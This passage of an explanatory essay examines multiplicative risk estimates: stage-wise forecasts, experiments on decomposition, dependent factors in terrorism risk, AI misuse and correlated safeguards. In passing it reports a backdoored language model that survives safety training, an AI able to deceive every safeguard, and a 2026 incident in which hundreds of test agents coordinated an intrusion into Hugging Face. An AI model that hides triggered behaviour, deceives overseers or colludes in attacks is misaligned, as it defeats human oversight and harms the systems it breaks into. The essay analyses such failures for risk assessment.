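The stages make a better test possible, because an observer can check the later probabilities once the earlier stages have passed. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's chain implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that he would survive the other two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Arbital's entry argues that Silver's mistake was most likely in these later probabilities. It says Silver might have been right in August to think Trump a long shot, but wrong about what the world would be like if Trump won the early stages.

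This is good evidence, but slightly weaker than it looks, because traders in the markets knew how Trump had got through the first four stages. Silver's 25% had to cover every way he might have done so, including narrowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fifth of the ways of reaching the fifth stage would have left Trump as strong as he was in March, with a 75% chance of winning the nomination, and that the rest would have left him with a 12.5% chance. The average is 25%, which matches Silver's figure. Silver's estimate for the later stages would then have been right, even though Trump happened to reach them in an unusually strong position.

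In a May 2016 post, summarised in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver said his team had made a big mistake and hadn't merely been unlucky. His early forecasts used no statistical model, and there had been too few past nominations to justify so low a number. According to the MetaFilter post *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he thought 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", which is five to seven and a half times his original figure. He was also slow to revise it. Morris (2016) reports in Fortune that he still gave Trump only 12% or 13% in early January.

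### Arguments for splitting anyway

Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he wrote his report. He accepts that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, or may get a lower overall probability just because there are more premises. But he replies that refusing to split a question is also risky, because an argument with only one or two premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to happen. He also points out that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes really do require many conditions.

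He also tried using fewer steps. His three-premise version gives about 4.6%, against 5.1% for the original six. If the number of premises had been lowering his answer, the shorter version should have come out higher. The biggest change is at the end of the chain, where the last three original premises multiply to about 25%, but he gave the single premise that replaced them 20%. Part of that drop may be legitimate, because the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems.

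The check is weak, however, because the same person did both calculations and knew the first answer. Carlsmith doubts that it does much to remove the bias, because he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He suggests that one could also expand the argument into many more premises to reveal hidden conditions. A proper test would randomly assign different people to answer either the three-premise or the six-premise questions.

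Jeff Kaufman defended the method more directly, because Yudkowsky had called one of his blog posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future technology would revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), he answers that he did use conditional probabilities. For instance, he thought simulating a revived brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He agrees that this sort of imagining is hard and that the difficulty is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admits that an early version of his model had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

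Kaufman's best example of success is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step and multiply. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures. But businesses can observe thousands of customers going through every step, while no one has yet seen a frozen person revived.

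In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, the forecaster Gregory Lewis said that good forecasters often split questions about world politics into steps, although the longest chain he could remember using had four. He thought splitting helped because people overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. After a border clash, for example, they go straight to estimating the probability of war without asking how often such clashes lead to war. Lewis and Yudkowsky agree that splitting tends to lower an estimate, but they disagree about whether the original estimate was too high.

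### Experiments on wholes and parts

People can misjudge the chance of a compound event even when they know the chance of each step. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags. One bet won if a single draw from a half-red bag came out red, a 50% chance. Another won only if seven draws in a row came out red from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. Most people preferred this second bet, although its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%. They also preferred the 50% bet to one that needed at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance. They overestimated the chance that all seven draws would be red and underestimated the chance that at least one would be, apparently because they stayed too close to the 90% and 10% chances for a single draw.

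Experts make a related mistake about world events. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a study of 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their answers averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended, and their answers averaged 0.47%, although two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The invasion made the story more believable by supplying a reason for the break.

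People who judge a detailed story as a whole often overestimate its probability. But splitting the question into parts introduces a different problem, because people then pay too much attention to whichever parts are listed.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and so on, ending with "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" about 8%. Others saw a version without three of the branches. They should have given "all other problems" about 47% to cover the missing causes, but they gave it only about 14%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave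 the pair a larger share than the single branch.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around this last effect, in which naming the parts of an event makes it seem more likely. In one study, 120 Stanford students estimated the probabilities of different causes of death for a randomly chosen American. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%. More than 90% of American deaths actually had natural causes, so listing the parts made the estimates more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones.

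This also explains how splitting can push an estimate down. When Carlsmith lists six things that must all happen for disaster, he also lists six ways for disaster not to happen. Kaufman's list of everything that could go wrong with cryonics did this more openly, and his many "other" categories are what Tversky and Koehler's theory would predict. If he had listed a dozen ways revival could succeed, the same bias would have favoured success. Forecasters who break a disaster into necessary steps therefore risk an estimate that is too low, while those who list many separate routes to disaster risk one that is too high.

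### Experiments on accuracy

These studies show that a question's wording changes the answer, but they mostly don't measure whether splitting the question makes the answers more accurate. Researchers have tested that more directly with quantities that can be looked up. In one early problem, people estimated how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, either directly or by first estimating the population, family size, the share of families with cameras and so on.

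Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested when splitting an estimate into parts improves it in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), using 10 problems and 1,078 estimates from 280 people. Estimating the parts and multiplying them improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about. For other problems, it often made the estimates worse. MacGregor's review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), also recommends splitting the problem when uncertainty about the whole is high and estimating it directly otherwise.

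In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin found no benefit from breaking estimates into parts. Participants gave probability distributions for seven quantities, such as the area of forest in Pennsylvania. They estimated some directly, some with their own breakdown and some with one the researchers supplied. Neither kind of breakdown improved accuracy or calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. Calibration matters for risk models because they need to represent uncertainty accurately as well as give a good central estimate.

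Forecasting tournaments offer only indirect evidence on whether splitting a forecast into steps makes it more accurate. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that about an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in the tournaments that made superforecasters famous. But the training taught several techniques together, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

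Language models make it easier to run a separate test. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested AI forecasters on questions about events in the last months of 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug by a certain date. It scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

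An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 randomly sampled questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read this material before making the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without subquestions to 0.132 with them. The abstract calls the improvement significant, but the 95% intervals overlap substantially (0.122 to 0.161 and 0.115 to 0.149). The forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of 10,000 resamples of the questions, which is promising but not conclusive.

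The whole gain came from better calibration. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, a larger improvement than in the Brier score, because the forecasts also got slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. This result is more encouraging for calibration than what Henrion and his colleagues found, but the two experiments tested different things. Gemini never had to multiply the answers to the subquestions, so it could ignore a bad answer or allow for the outcome happening by another route. The subquestions also came with extra research, some of it two days newer, so part of the improvement may have come from having more information. A fairer comparison would give the other forecasts the same amount of extra research without subquestions.

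Subquestions need careful wording if their answers are to be multiplied. A prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asks models to split a question into "independent (or semi-independent)" factual components, using a company's possible bankruptcy as the example. This is reasonable for deciding what to research, but separate answers about debt, revenue and the market aren't conditional probabilities, so forecasters shouldn't simply multiply them.

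Forecasts of the parts can also help check the forecast of the whole. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests a method that makes a forecaster's answers to related questions consistent, so that, for example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Across 1,587 questions from prediction markets and datasets, the Brier score improved from 0.152 to between 0.137 and 0.139 in three runs. A forecaster can be consistent and still wrong, but a consistency check would have exposed the problem with giving the seventeen Republicans a combined 27% chance.

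### When splitting is likely to help

MacGregor and Armstrong's result makes sense if the parts are more familiar than the whole. Most people have a fair idea of a country's population and the size of a family, but their direct guess at how much film the country uses could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Errors in the parts also partly cancel when they go in random directions. If five factors are each typically wrong by a factor of 2 in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5. If all five are too low by a factor of 2, the product is too low by a factor of 32.

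Errors have less room to cancel when the numbers being multiplied are probabilities, because no probability can exceed 1. If a step has a 95% chance of happening, a forecaster can overestimate that chance by only about a twentieth, but can underestimate it by almost half by putting it at 50%. Multiplication is therefore a poor way to forecast a long chain of likely steps, unless the forecaster is willing to say 95% when she means it. It is much safer for a short chain with a few real uncertainties, and merging steps that would probably happen together leaves fewer chances to underestimate.

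By these standards, the six-premise argument is a mixed case. It has more steps than Lewis remembered using for world politics. The chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity after a trillion dollars of damage is also hardly more familiar than the chance of disaster as a whole. The parts of an estimate of AI-assisted cybercrime are arguably more familiar, because security researchers can observe many attacks, but SaferAI still needs rules for deciding how many steps to use.

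For a question like Carlsmith's, it makes sense to estimate both the probability of each premise and the overall probability of disaster, preferably before calculating the product. Kokotajlo did something close to this. The gap between his two figures is useful because it implies that either there are routes to disaster outside the premises, the premises deserve higher probabilities, or the overall estimate is too high.

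## When the factors are not independent

Good estimates of the factors can still give a bad estimate of the whole if the factors are related. In the earlier example of the storm and the power cut, treating the two as independent made the result 7.5 times too small. Risk models often use factors that are averages over many attackers, targets or AI systems, and the product of these averages can be wrong for the same reason, even if each average is correct.

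### How large the error can be

Suppose two factors, X and Y, vary from case to case, and write E[X] for the average of X over all the cases. The covariance of X and Y measures how much they rise and fall together:

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y])]

In each case, you take the amount by which X exceeds its average, multiply it by the amount by which Y exceeds its own average, and then average the results. The covariance is positive if high values of X tend to come with high values of Y, and negative if they tend to come with low ones. Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives a rule that always holds:

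E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Multiplying the averages therefore gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero, as it is whenever the factors are independent.

In an invented example, X is the chance that somebody attacks a site this year and Y is the chance that an attack there would succeed. Each factor is 0.1 at half the sites and 0.9 at the other half, so both average 0.5.

| All figures invented | Product of the averages | Covariance | Average of the product |
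|---|---|---|---|
| Factors independent | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Factors move together | 0.25 | +0.16 | 0.41 |
| Factors move oppositely | 0.25 | −0.16 | 0.09 |

Suppose two factors are each 0.9 at half the sites and 0.1 at the other half, so both average 0.5. If they are high at the same sites, the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at half the sites and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 at the rest, for an average of 0.41. If one is high wherever the other is low, the risk is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at every site. An analyst who knows only the two factor averages can't tell these cases apart, although the average risk is more than four times as high in the first as in the second.

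The chain rule still works here, but it needs the chance of success *given an attack*, which is an average over attacks, not sites. When the factors move together, nine in ten attacks happen at sites where attacks usually succeed, so this average is 0.82 and the probability of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. An inspector who visits every site once would estimate the chance of success at 0.5, while an estimate from past attacks would be 0.82.

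The error can grow quickly with the number of factors. With three such factors that all move together, the true average of their product is 0.365, about three times the 0.125 from multiplying their averages. With six, the true average is 17 times the result of multiplying the averages.

The error also depends on how much the factors vary. Dividing the rule above by the product of the averages shows that the true answer is that product multiplied by 1 + r × cX × cY, where r is the correlation between the factors (from −1 to 1) and each c is a factor's standard deviation divided by its average. In the example, cX and cY are both 0.8, so the true answer can be up to 64% higher than the product of the averages. If the factors only varied between 0.45 and 0.55, the error could not exceed 1%. The same arithmetic applies when an analyst is uncertain about the factors and learning that one is high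 would make her raise her estimates of the others.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk analysts have argued about dependent factors at length in the case of terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had to decide where protection was most needed. In many cases it used this formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

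Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department didn't apply the formula consistently. Its grant programme at first treated risk as roughly equal to population, then added several scores, and later moved to multiplication. The agency that distributes the grants lacked the staff to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1.0 for all of them. It usually gave threat 20% of the weight and consequence 80%. Since consequence depended mainly on population, the calculation still came close to ranking places by population.

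Even a department that measured all three factors well would face the deeper problem that they may not be independent. The National Research Council notes that storms strike at random, while soft targets attract terrorists. Strengthening a building may therefore change where the next attacker goes.

Suppose, using invented figures, one attack will happen this year at one of two sites. Each site has a vulnerability of 0.5 and a consequence of 100. The threat is 0.8 at site 1 and 0.2 at site 2, so the total risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 50. A new defence halves the vulnerability of site 1 to 0.25. The effect on the total risk depends on how the attackers respond.

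| All figures invented | Threat at site 1 | Threat at site 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new defence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Attackers don't react | 0.8 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Half of site 1's attackers switch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40 |
| All of them switch | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| All of them give up | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |

Multiplying by the old threat values gives 30, which is right only if no attacker reacts to the defence. If all the attackers switch, the defence achieves nothing. If it deters them altogether, it achieves twice as much as the formula predicts. According to the National Research Council, analysts who ignore switching tend to overstate what a defence achieves, and those who ignore deterrence tend to understate it.

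The threats of 0.8 and 0.2 were correct for the old defences, but the decision depended on the threats under the new ones, so measuring the original factors better wouldn't have helped. The National Research Council accepts that analysts could in principle estimate and multiply conditional probabilities that capture how the factors depend on one another. But it says feedbacks, in which a choice about one factor changes the others, "cannot be represented so simply".

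### The dispute over the formula

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among its components and that the risks it gives for separate targets don't add up properly. He also argued that a defender can't determine from the scores how best to divide a budget, and that the three numbers being multiplied are subjective and ambiguous.

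Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, went further and argued that publishing an estimate can make it false. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns of the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they seem too difficult, so he carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore don't happen, whatever order the experts choose. Another attacker might simply copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

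Both of these examples assume that the attacker has seen the analysis, so a defender could keep it secret. But secrecy doesn't help in another of their examples, where the attacker only knows something about his own side. For this example, they invent a record of about 2,100 past attacks of two types, A and B.

| Brown and Cox's invented figures | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
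| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks, for both elite and ordinary attackers. Type A looks more dangerous in the top row, at 46% against 11%, only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only that row will conclude that she is about four times as vulnerable to type A and will strengthen her defences against it. If the new defences push both groups towards type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The 46% and 11% are accurate records, but they depend on who carried out which attacks, and the new defences will change that.

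The formula's main defenders were Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* Brown and Cox criticized. They called expected losses "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and held that every probability depends on what the person stating it knows, for terrorism as much as for floods or reactors. Ezell later replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, that his article had already discussed the method's limits, and that "toy examples" did not prove that the critics' methods would work on real problems.

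Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't account for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. They added that a single counterexample, however small, disproves a general claim.

The examples prove that the formula can rank targets in the wrong order, but they don't show how often it does so in practice, and someone can call a formula a useful first-order indicator without claiming that it always works. But an agency that spends public money based on a formula should have some evidence that it works, and Brown and Cox say that nobody had ever shown this one to do better than chance. They also cite Philip Tetlock's research on political experts as evidence that expert forecasts of conflict tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. The superforecasters' record in later tournaments makes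 that hard to accept as a general rule, although those forecasters weren't predicting opponents who could read their forecasts.

The two sides disagree less about what analysts can know than their tone suggests. An analyst may not know what an attacker has found out, but she can list the possibilities and work out what he would do in each case. Brown and Cox do this themselves, using ordinary probabilities. They object to asking an expert for one fixed probability of attack and going no further.

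The National Research Council mostly sided with the critics. It approved of threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise information, but concluded that their product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It told the department to write Risk = f(T, V, C) instead, meaning that risk is some function of the three. This is safer because it doesn't imply that the factors should be multiplied, but it can't produce a number until somebody specifies the function.

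### Modelling the attacker's best response

Cox's proposed replacement is a model with two levels. For each way of spending the budget, the defender works out which attack would then suit the attacker best. She chooses the option that leaves her best off after he has made that choice. If the attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible, the defender looks for the defence *d* that makes the largest value of

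Vᵢ(*d*) × Cᵢ

across all sites *i* as small as possible. Vulnerability and consequence are still multiplied together, but threat is now a result of the model and no longer something an expert has to guess.

Suppose the defender of the two sites could use the same budget to lower each site's vulnerability by 0.125 instead of lowering one site's by 0.25.

| All figures invented | Risk if attackers don't react | Risk if attackers choose the best target |
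|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 50 | 50 |
| Whole budget on site 1 | 30 | 50 |
| Budget split equally | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Spending the whole budget on site 1 is the best plan if threats are fixed, but it is worthless if attackers respond, in which case splitting the budget is better.

This kind of model, however, depends on the assumptions that attackers can see the defences, can easily switch targets and want what the analyst thinks they want. A group that hates what site 1 stands for may attack it however well defended it is, and then the whole budget should go there. The National Research Council recommended exploring such models but said that full game-theoretic methods weren't ready for problems of realistic complexity. Armed forces have used game-theoretic models for decades, but most national armies have written doctrines that an opponent can study, while a terrorist group's plans may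 exist only in the heads of a few people in hiding.

A defender who can't predict the attacker's response can look for a plan that does tolerably well whatever the attacker does. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an attacker who has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

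The best defense may depend on whether the attacker can do research before he chooses between A and B. If he can't, the obvious plan is to defend heavily against B, which is twice as likely to succeed. If he can find out whether B would work, he will switch to A whenever it wouldn't, which is 40% of the time. If he can investigate both, he will attack only when he knows he will succeed. The table gives the expected deaths under the paper's assumptions, including that he prefers A if both would work.

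| Expected deaths, from Brown and Cox's invented figures | Defend heavily against A | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't investigate | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Attacker can investigate B | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Attacker can investigate both | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending heavily against B is best only if the attacker can't learn anything useful. Light protection against both never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths, while the worst case for defending against B alone is 342,000. Choosing the plan with the least bad worst case is a form of robust optimisation, and it doesn't require the defender to estimate how likely each row is. But she gives up the best possible result, 60,000 expected deaths. If she were nearly sure that the attacker couldn't investigate, she would be right to concentrate on B.

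### Ability and motive in the misuse of AI

A person who uses AI to cause a catastrophe must want to do it and be able to, so many models multiply something like motive by something like ability. These factors may well be related. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses biological weapons in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. An important part of his worry is that AI changes the relationship between motive and ability.

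Making a dangerous pathogen has taken years of training, and people who complete that training usually have careers and reputations to lose. If they are less likely than others to want a massacre, ability and motive are negatively correlated, which has kept the risk below the product of the two averages. An AI system that gives expert help to anyone who asks could remove that protection.

In an invented population of 100 million, AI raises the number of people with the ability tenfold, while the number with the motive stays the same.

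| All figures invented | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with the ability | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People with the motive | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with both, if ability and motive are independent | 10 | 100 |
| People with both, if trained experts rarely have the motive and AI helps people at random | 0.1 | about 90 |
| People with both, if trained experts rarely have the motive and half of those with the motive get help from AI | 0.1 | about 5,000 |

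In the last two rows, trained experts are a hundred times less likely than the average person to have the motive. If AI spreads the ability at random, the number of dangerous people rises about 900-fold, even though the number of able people rises only tenfold. Assuming independence gives nearly the right number with AI in this case, because help that reaches people at random breaks the link between ability and motive. But people who want to cause harm are more likely to seek help with it, and if half of them get it, the independent estimate of 100 is 50 times too low.

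Real figures could be far less alarming. Developers try to make their models refuse such requests, and following instructions is only part of making a weapon. But a test of how much AI improves an average volunteer's ability doesn't measure how many of the people AI helps have the motive. A multiplicative model needs the frequency of the motive among people who gain the ability, which is harder to measure than its frequency in the whole population.

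Misusers can also switch between AI systems, as terrorists can switch between targets. If one developer makes its model refuse more often, it may record half as much misuse, but total misuse will fall by less if people move to a rival's equally capable model that refuses less often. SaferAI acknowledges that its cybercrime model leaves out dependence between factors.

### Safeguards that fail together

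Developers often use several safeguards at once, in the hope that one will work if another fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much it can reduce risk. If each of ten safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, as long as the failures are independent. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

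The truth is probably somewhere in between, but even a weak connection between safeguards can undo most of the benefit of having several. Suppose, with invented figures, that each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing overall. This includes a 1% chance of a condition that disables all of them, such as an AI system capable enough to deceive every one. Otherwise, they fail independently.

| Number of safeguards (invented example) | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 1% shared cause |
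|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

With the shared cause, the last seven safeguards barely reduce the risk, and the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 100 million. An eleventh safeguard of the same kind would also barely reduce the risk, but one that failed 30% of the time and didn't share the weakness would cut the chance that every safeguard fails from 1% to 0.3%. This is why Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer techniques with unusual weaknesses to more reliable ones that fail under the same conditions as the others.

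Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven general conditions under which they might fail. The techniques included training on human feedback, having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and altering a model's internal representations. One of the conditions is that developers may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as worse performance. Another is that AI capabilities may advance suddenly or to an extreme level. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many weaknesses are shared, though the techniques do differ. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can help identify which safeguards might fail together but can't be used to estimate the 1% in the table.

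Some experimental evidence of shared failure comes from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which Dung and Mai cite. The researchers gave a language model a hidden "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. They then applied three standard safety methods, including training on human feedback and training against attacks, and these could fail to remove the backdoor even in combination. Multiplying the three methods' failure rates on ordinary bad behaviour would have greatly overestimated the protection they gave.

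Several safeguards can fail from one shared cause even without an opponent. The National Research Council describes the delta east of San Francisco, where some 1,800 kilometres of old levees and canals protect farmland and much of Southern California's water supply. A single earthquake could break many kilometres of levee at once, so multiplying the chances of individual breaches would give a badly misleading estimate of the chance of many breaches. An opponent increases the danger of shared failure because he can search for the one method that gets past every safeguard.

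### Agents that influence one another

The number of AI agents in use can be similarly misleading. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Suppose an analyst had earlier given each of 1,200 agents a 1% chance (an invented figure) of joining such an attack. If the agents act independently, about 12 will join, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in 100,000. If they all make the same choice, there is a 99% chance that none will join and a 1% chance that all 1,200 will. The average is 12 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. But the expected harm is very different if 12 agents could do little damage and several hundred could do a great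 deal.

The incident also does not amount to 1,200 separate tests, since copies of the same model share the same training and may behave alike even if they never communicate. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, and the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if the agents were independent. The standard correction for correlated observations divides their number, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 agents provide about as much information as two independent ones.

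Dependence can make disaster more or less likely. In the earlier example of 20 developers, each with a 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, independence gave a 64% chance that at least one would do so. If the developers all use the same methods, so that either all of them fail or none do, the chance is only 5%. Positive dependence raises the chance that everything fails together and lowers the chance that at least one thing fails. Ignoring it therefore makes an estimate too low if disaster requires every failure, and too high if disaster requires only one.

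### When independence is a reasonable approximation

Multiplication works well for many natural hazards. The National Research Council traces the threat, vulnerability and consequence approach back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames, and it found the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes close to the state of the art. Rainfall doesn't depend on where the levees are weak, so engineers can strengthen one without changing their estimate of the rainfall.

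Modelers still can't multiply just any averages, because a severe storm is both more likely to break a levee and more damaging if it does. A hypothetical town with two kinds of storm illustrates the problem.

| All figures invented | Chance per year | Chance that the levee fails | Damage if it fails | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm | 9% | 1% | $100 million | $90,000 |
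| Severe storm | 1% | 50% | $2 billion | $10 million |

The expected loss is about $10.1 million a year. Averaged over all storms, the figures are a 10% chance of a storm, a 5.9% chance that the levee fails and $290 million of damage, which multiply to only $1.7 million. Flood analysts avoid this error by estimating the chance of each flow of water, the chance that the levee fails at that water level, and the damage from a flood of that size. After they separate the cases by severity, the remaining dependence may be small enough to ignore.

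Even here, people can respond over a longer period. The National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages building on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood gets through. A calculation that holds the consequences fixed may therefore be wrong over the next 30 years, even if it is fine for next year.

Some AI-assisted attacks, like floods, arrive regardless of how well each target is defended. For example, criminals might use AI to write one fraudulent email and send it to a million addresses. A small company deciding whether to buy an email filter can reasonably treat the number of these attempts as fixed. That stops being reasonable if most companies buy the same filter, which would give criminals a reason to get round it, or if AI makes it easy to study each company and pick out the weak ones.

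## What it means to say that risk is proportional to a factor

If a company's email filter stops half of the fraudulent messages that used to get through, the company can expect to lose half as much money to them. This assumes that the losses are proportional to the number of messages, so that doubling the number doubles the losses, with all else fixed. People make the same assumption about AI when they say, for example, that halving the number of users with access to a dangerous model would halve the risk from it.

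In a product, the assumption holds for every factor. If R = X × Y × Z, replacing X with X/2 gives

(X/2) × Y × Z = R/2

whatever Y and Z are. Percentage cuts therefore multiply. Cutting all three factors by 20% leaves 0.8³, or 51%, of the risk, and halving all three leaves an eighth. If any factor is zero, the risk is zero.

If risk is proportional to X, a graph of risk against X is a straight line through the origin. If the straight line instead starts above zero, each unit of X still adds the same amount of risk, but halving X removes less than half of the total. A probability can be proportional to a factor only over a limited range, because it can't exceed 1.

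### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, build an argument about spending on this property. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. The probability that a given danger causes extinction is

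p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that it gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. This is the chain rule again, since g and e are conditional probabilities.

The paper concludes that people should compare relative, not absolute, reductions in these probabilities. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Cutting c by five percentage points would halve the risk, while the same cut to g would reduce it by a quarter and the same cut to e would eliminate it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore ask which probability a given budget can halve the most times.

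The paper applies this to a large asteroid. Any catastrophe it causes will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and very hard to halve. Money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, or on securing food production, which lowers e.

When every layer has a decent chance of stopping the danger, they recommend spending on all three. This conclusion doesn't follow from the product alone, because it also depends on how quickly extra spending loses its effect. The next table compares two ways to spend three units of money, under three invented assumptions about what the money buys.

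| Effect of spending on one layer's failure probability (invented) | Risk left if one layer gets all three units | Risk left if each layer gets one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit halves it | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| The first unit halves it, and halving it again takes two more | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| The first two units do nothing, and the third cuts it to 1/20 | 1/20 | all of it |

Only the second assumption favours spreading the money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make this assumption, which is often sensible because people tend to take the cheapest precautions first. But an underground refuge may be useless until somebody has finished and stocked it, which is closer to the third assumption. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also say that defending every layer tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

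The calculation also assumes that strengthening one layer doesn't change the failure probabilities of the others. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't model interactions between layers. It gives the example of a pandemic in which travel restrictions slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment, which strengthens the response layer but weakens the resilience layer.

### When there is another route to disaster

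Halving a factor halves only the part of the risk that is proportional to it. Suppose a formula gives a 2% chance of disaster, and a separate route to disaster that the formula omits has a 3% chance. If the two can't both happen, the total is 5%. Halving a factor in the formula lowers its result to 1%, so the total falls to 4%. An analyst who looks only at the formula would report a 50% reduction, but the total risk has fallen by 20%.

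Further halvings achieve less and less.

| Times the factor is halved (invented example) | Risk from the formula | Risk from the other route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
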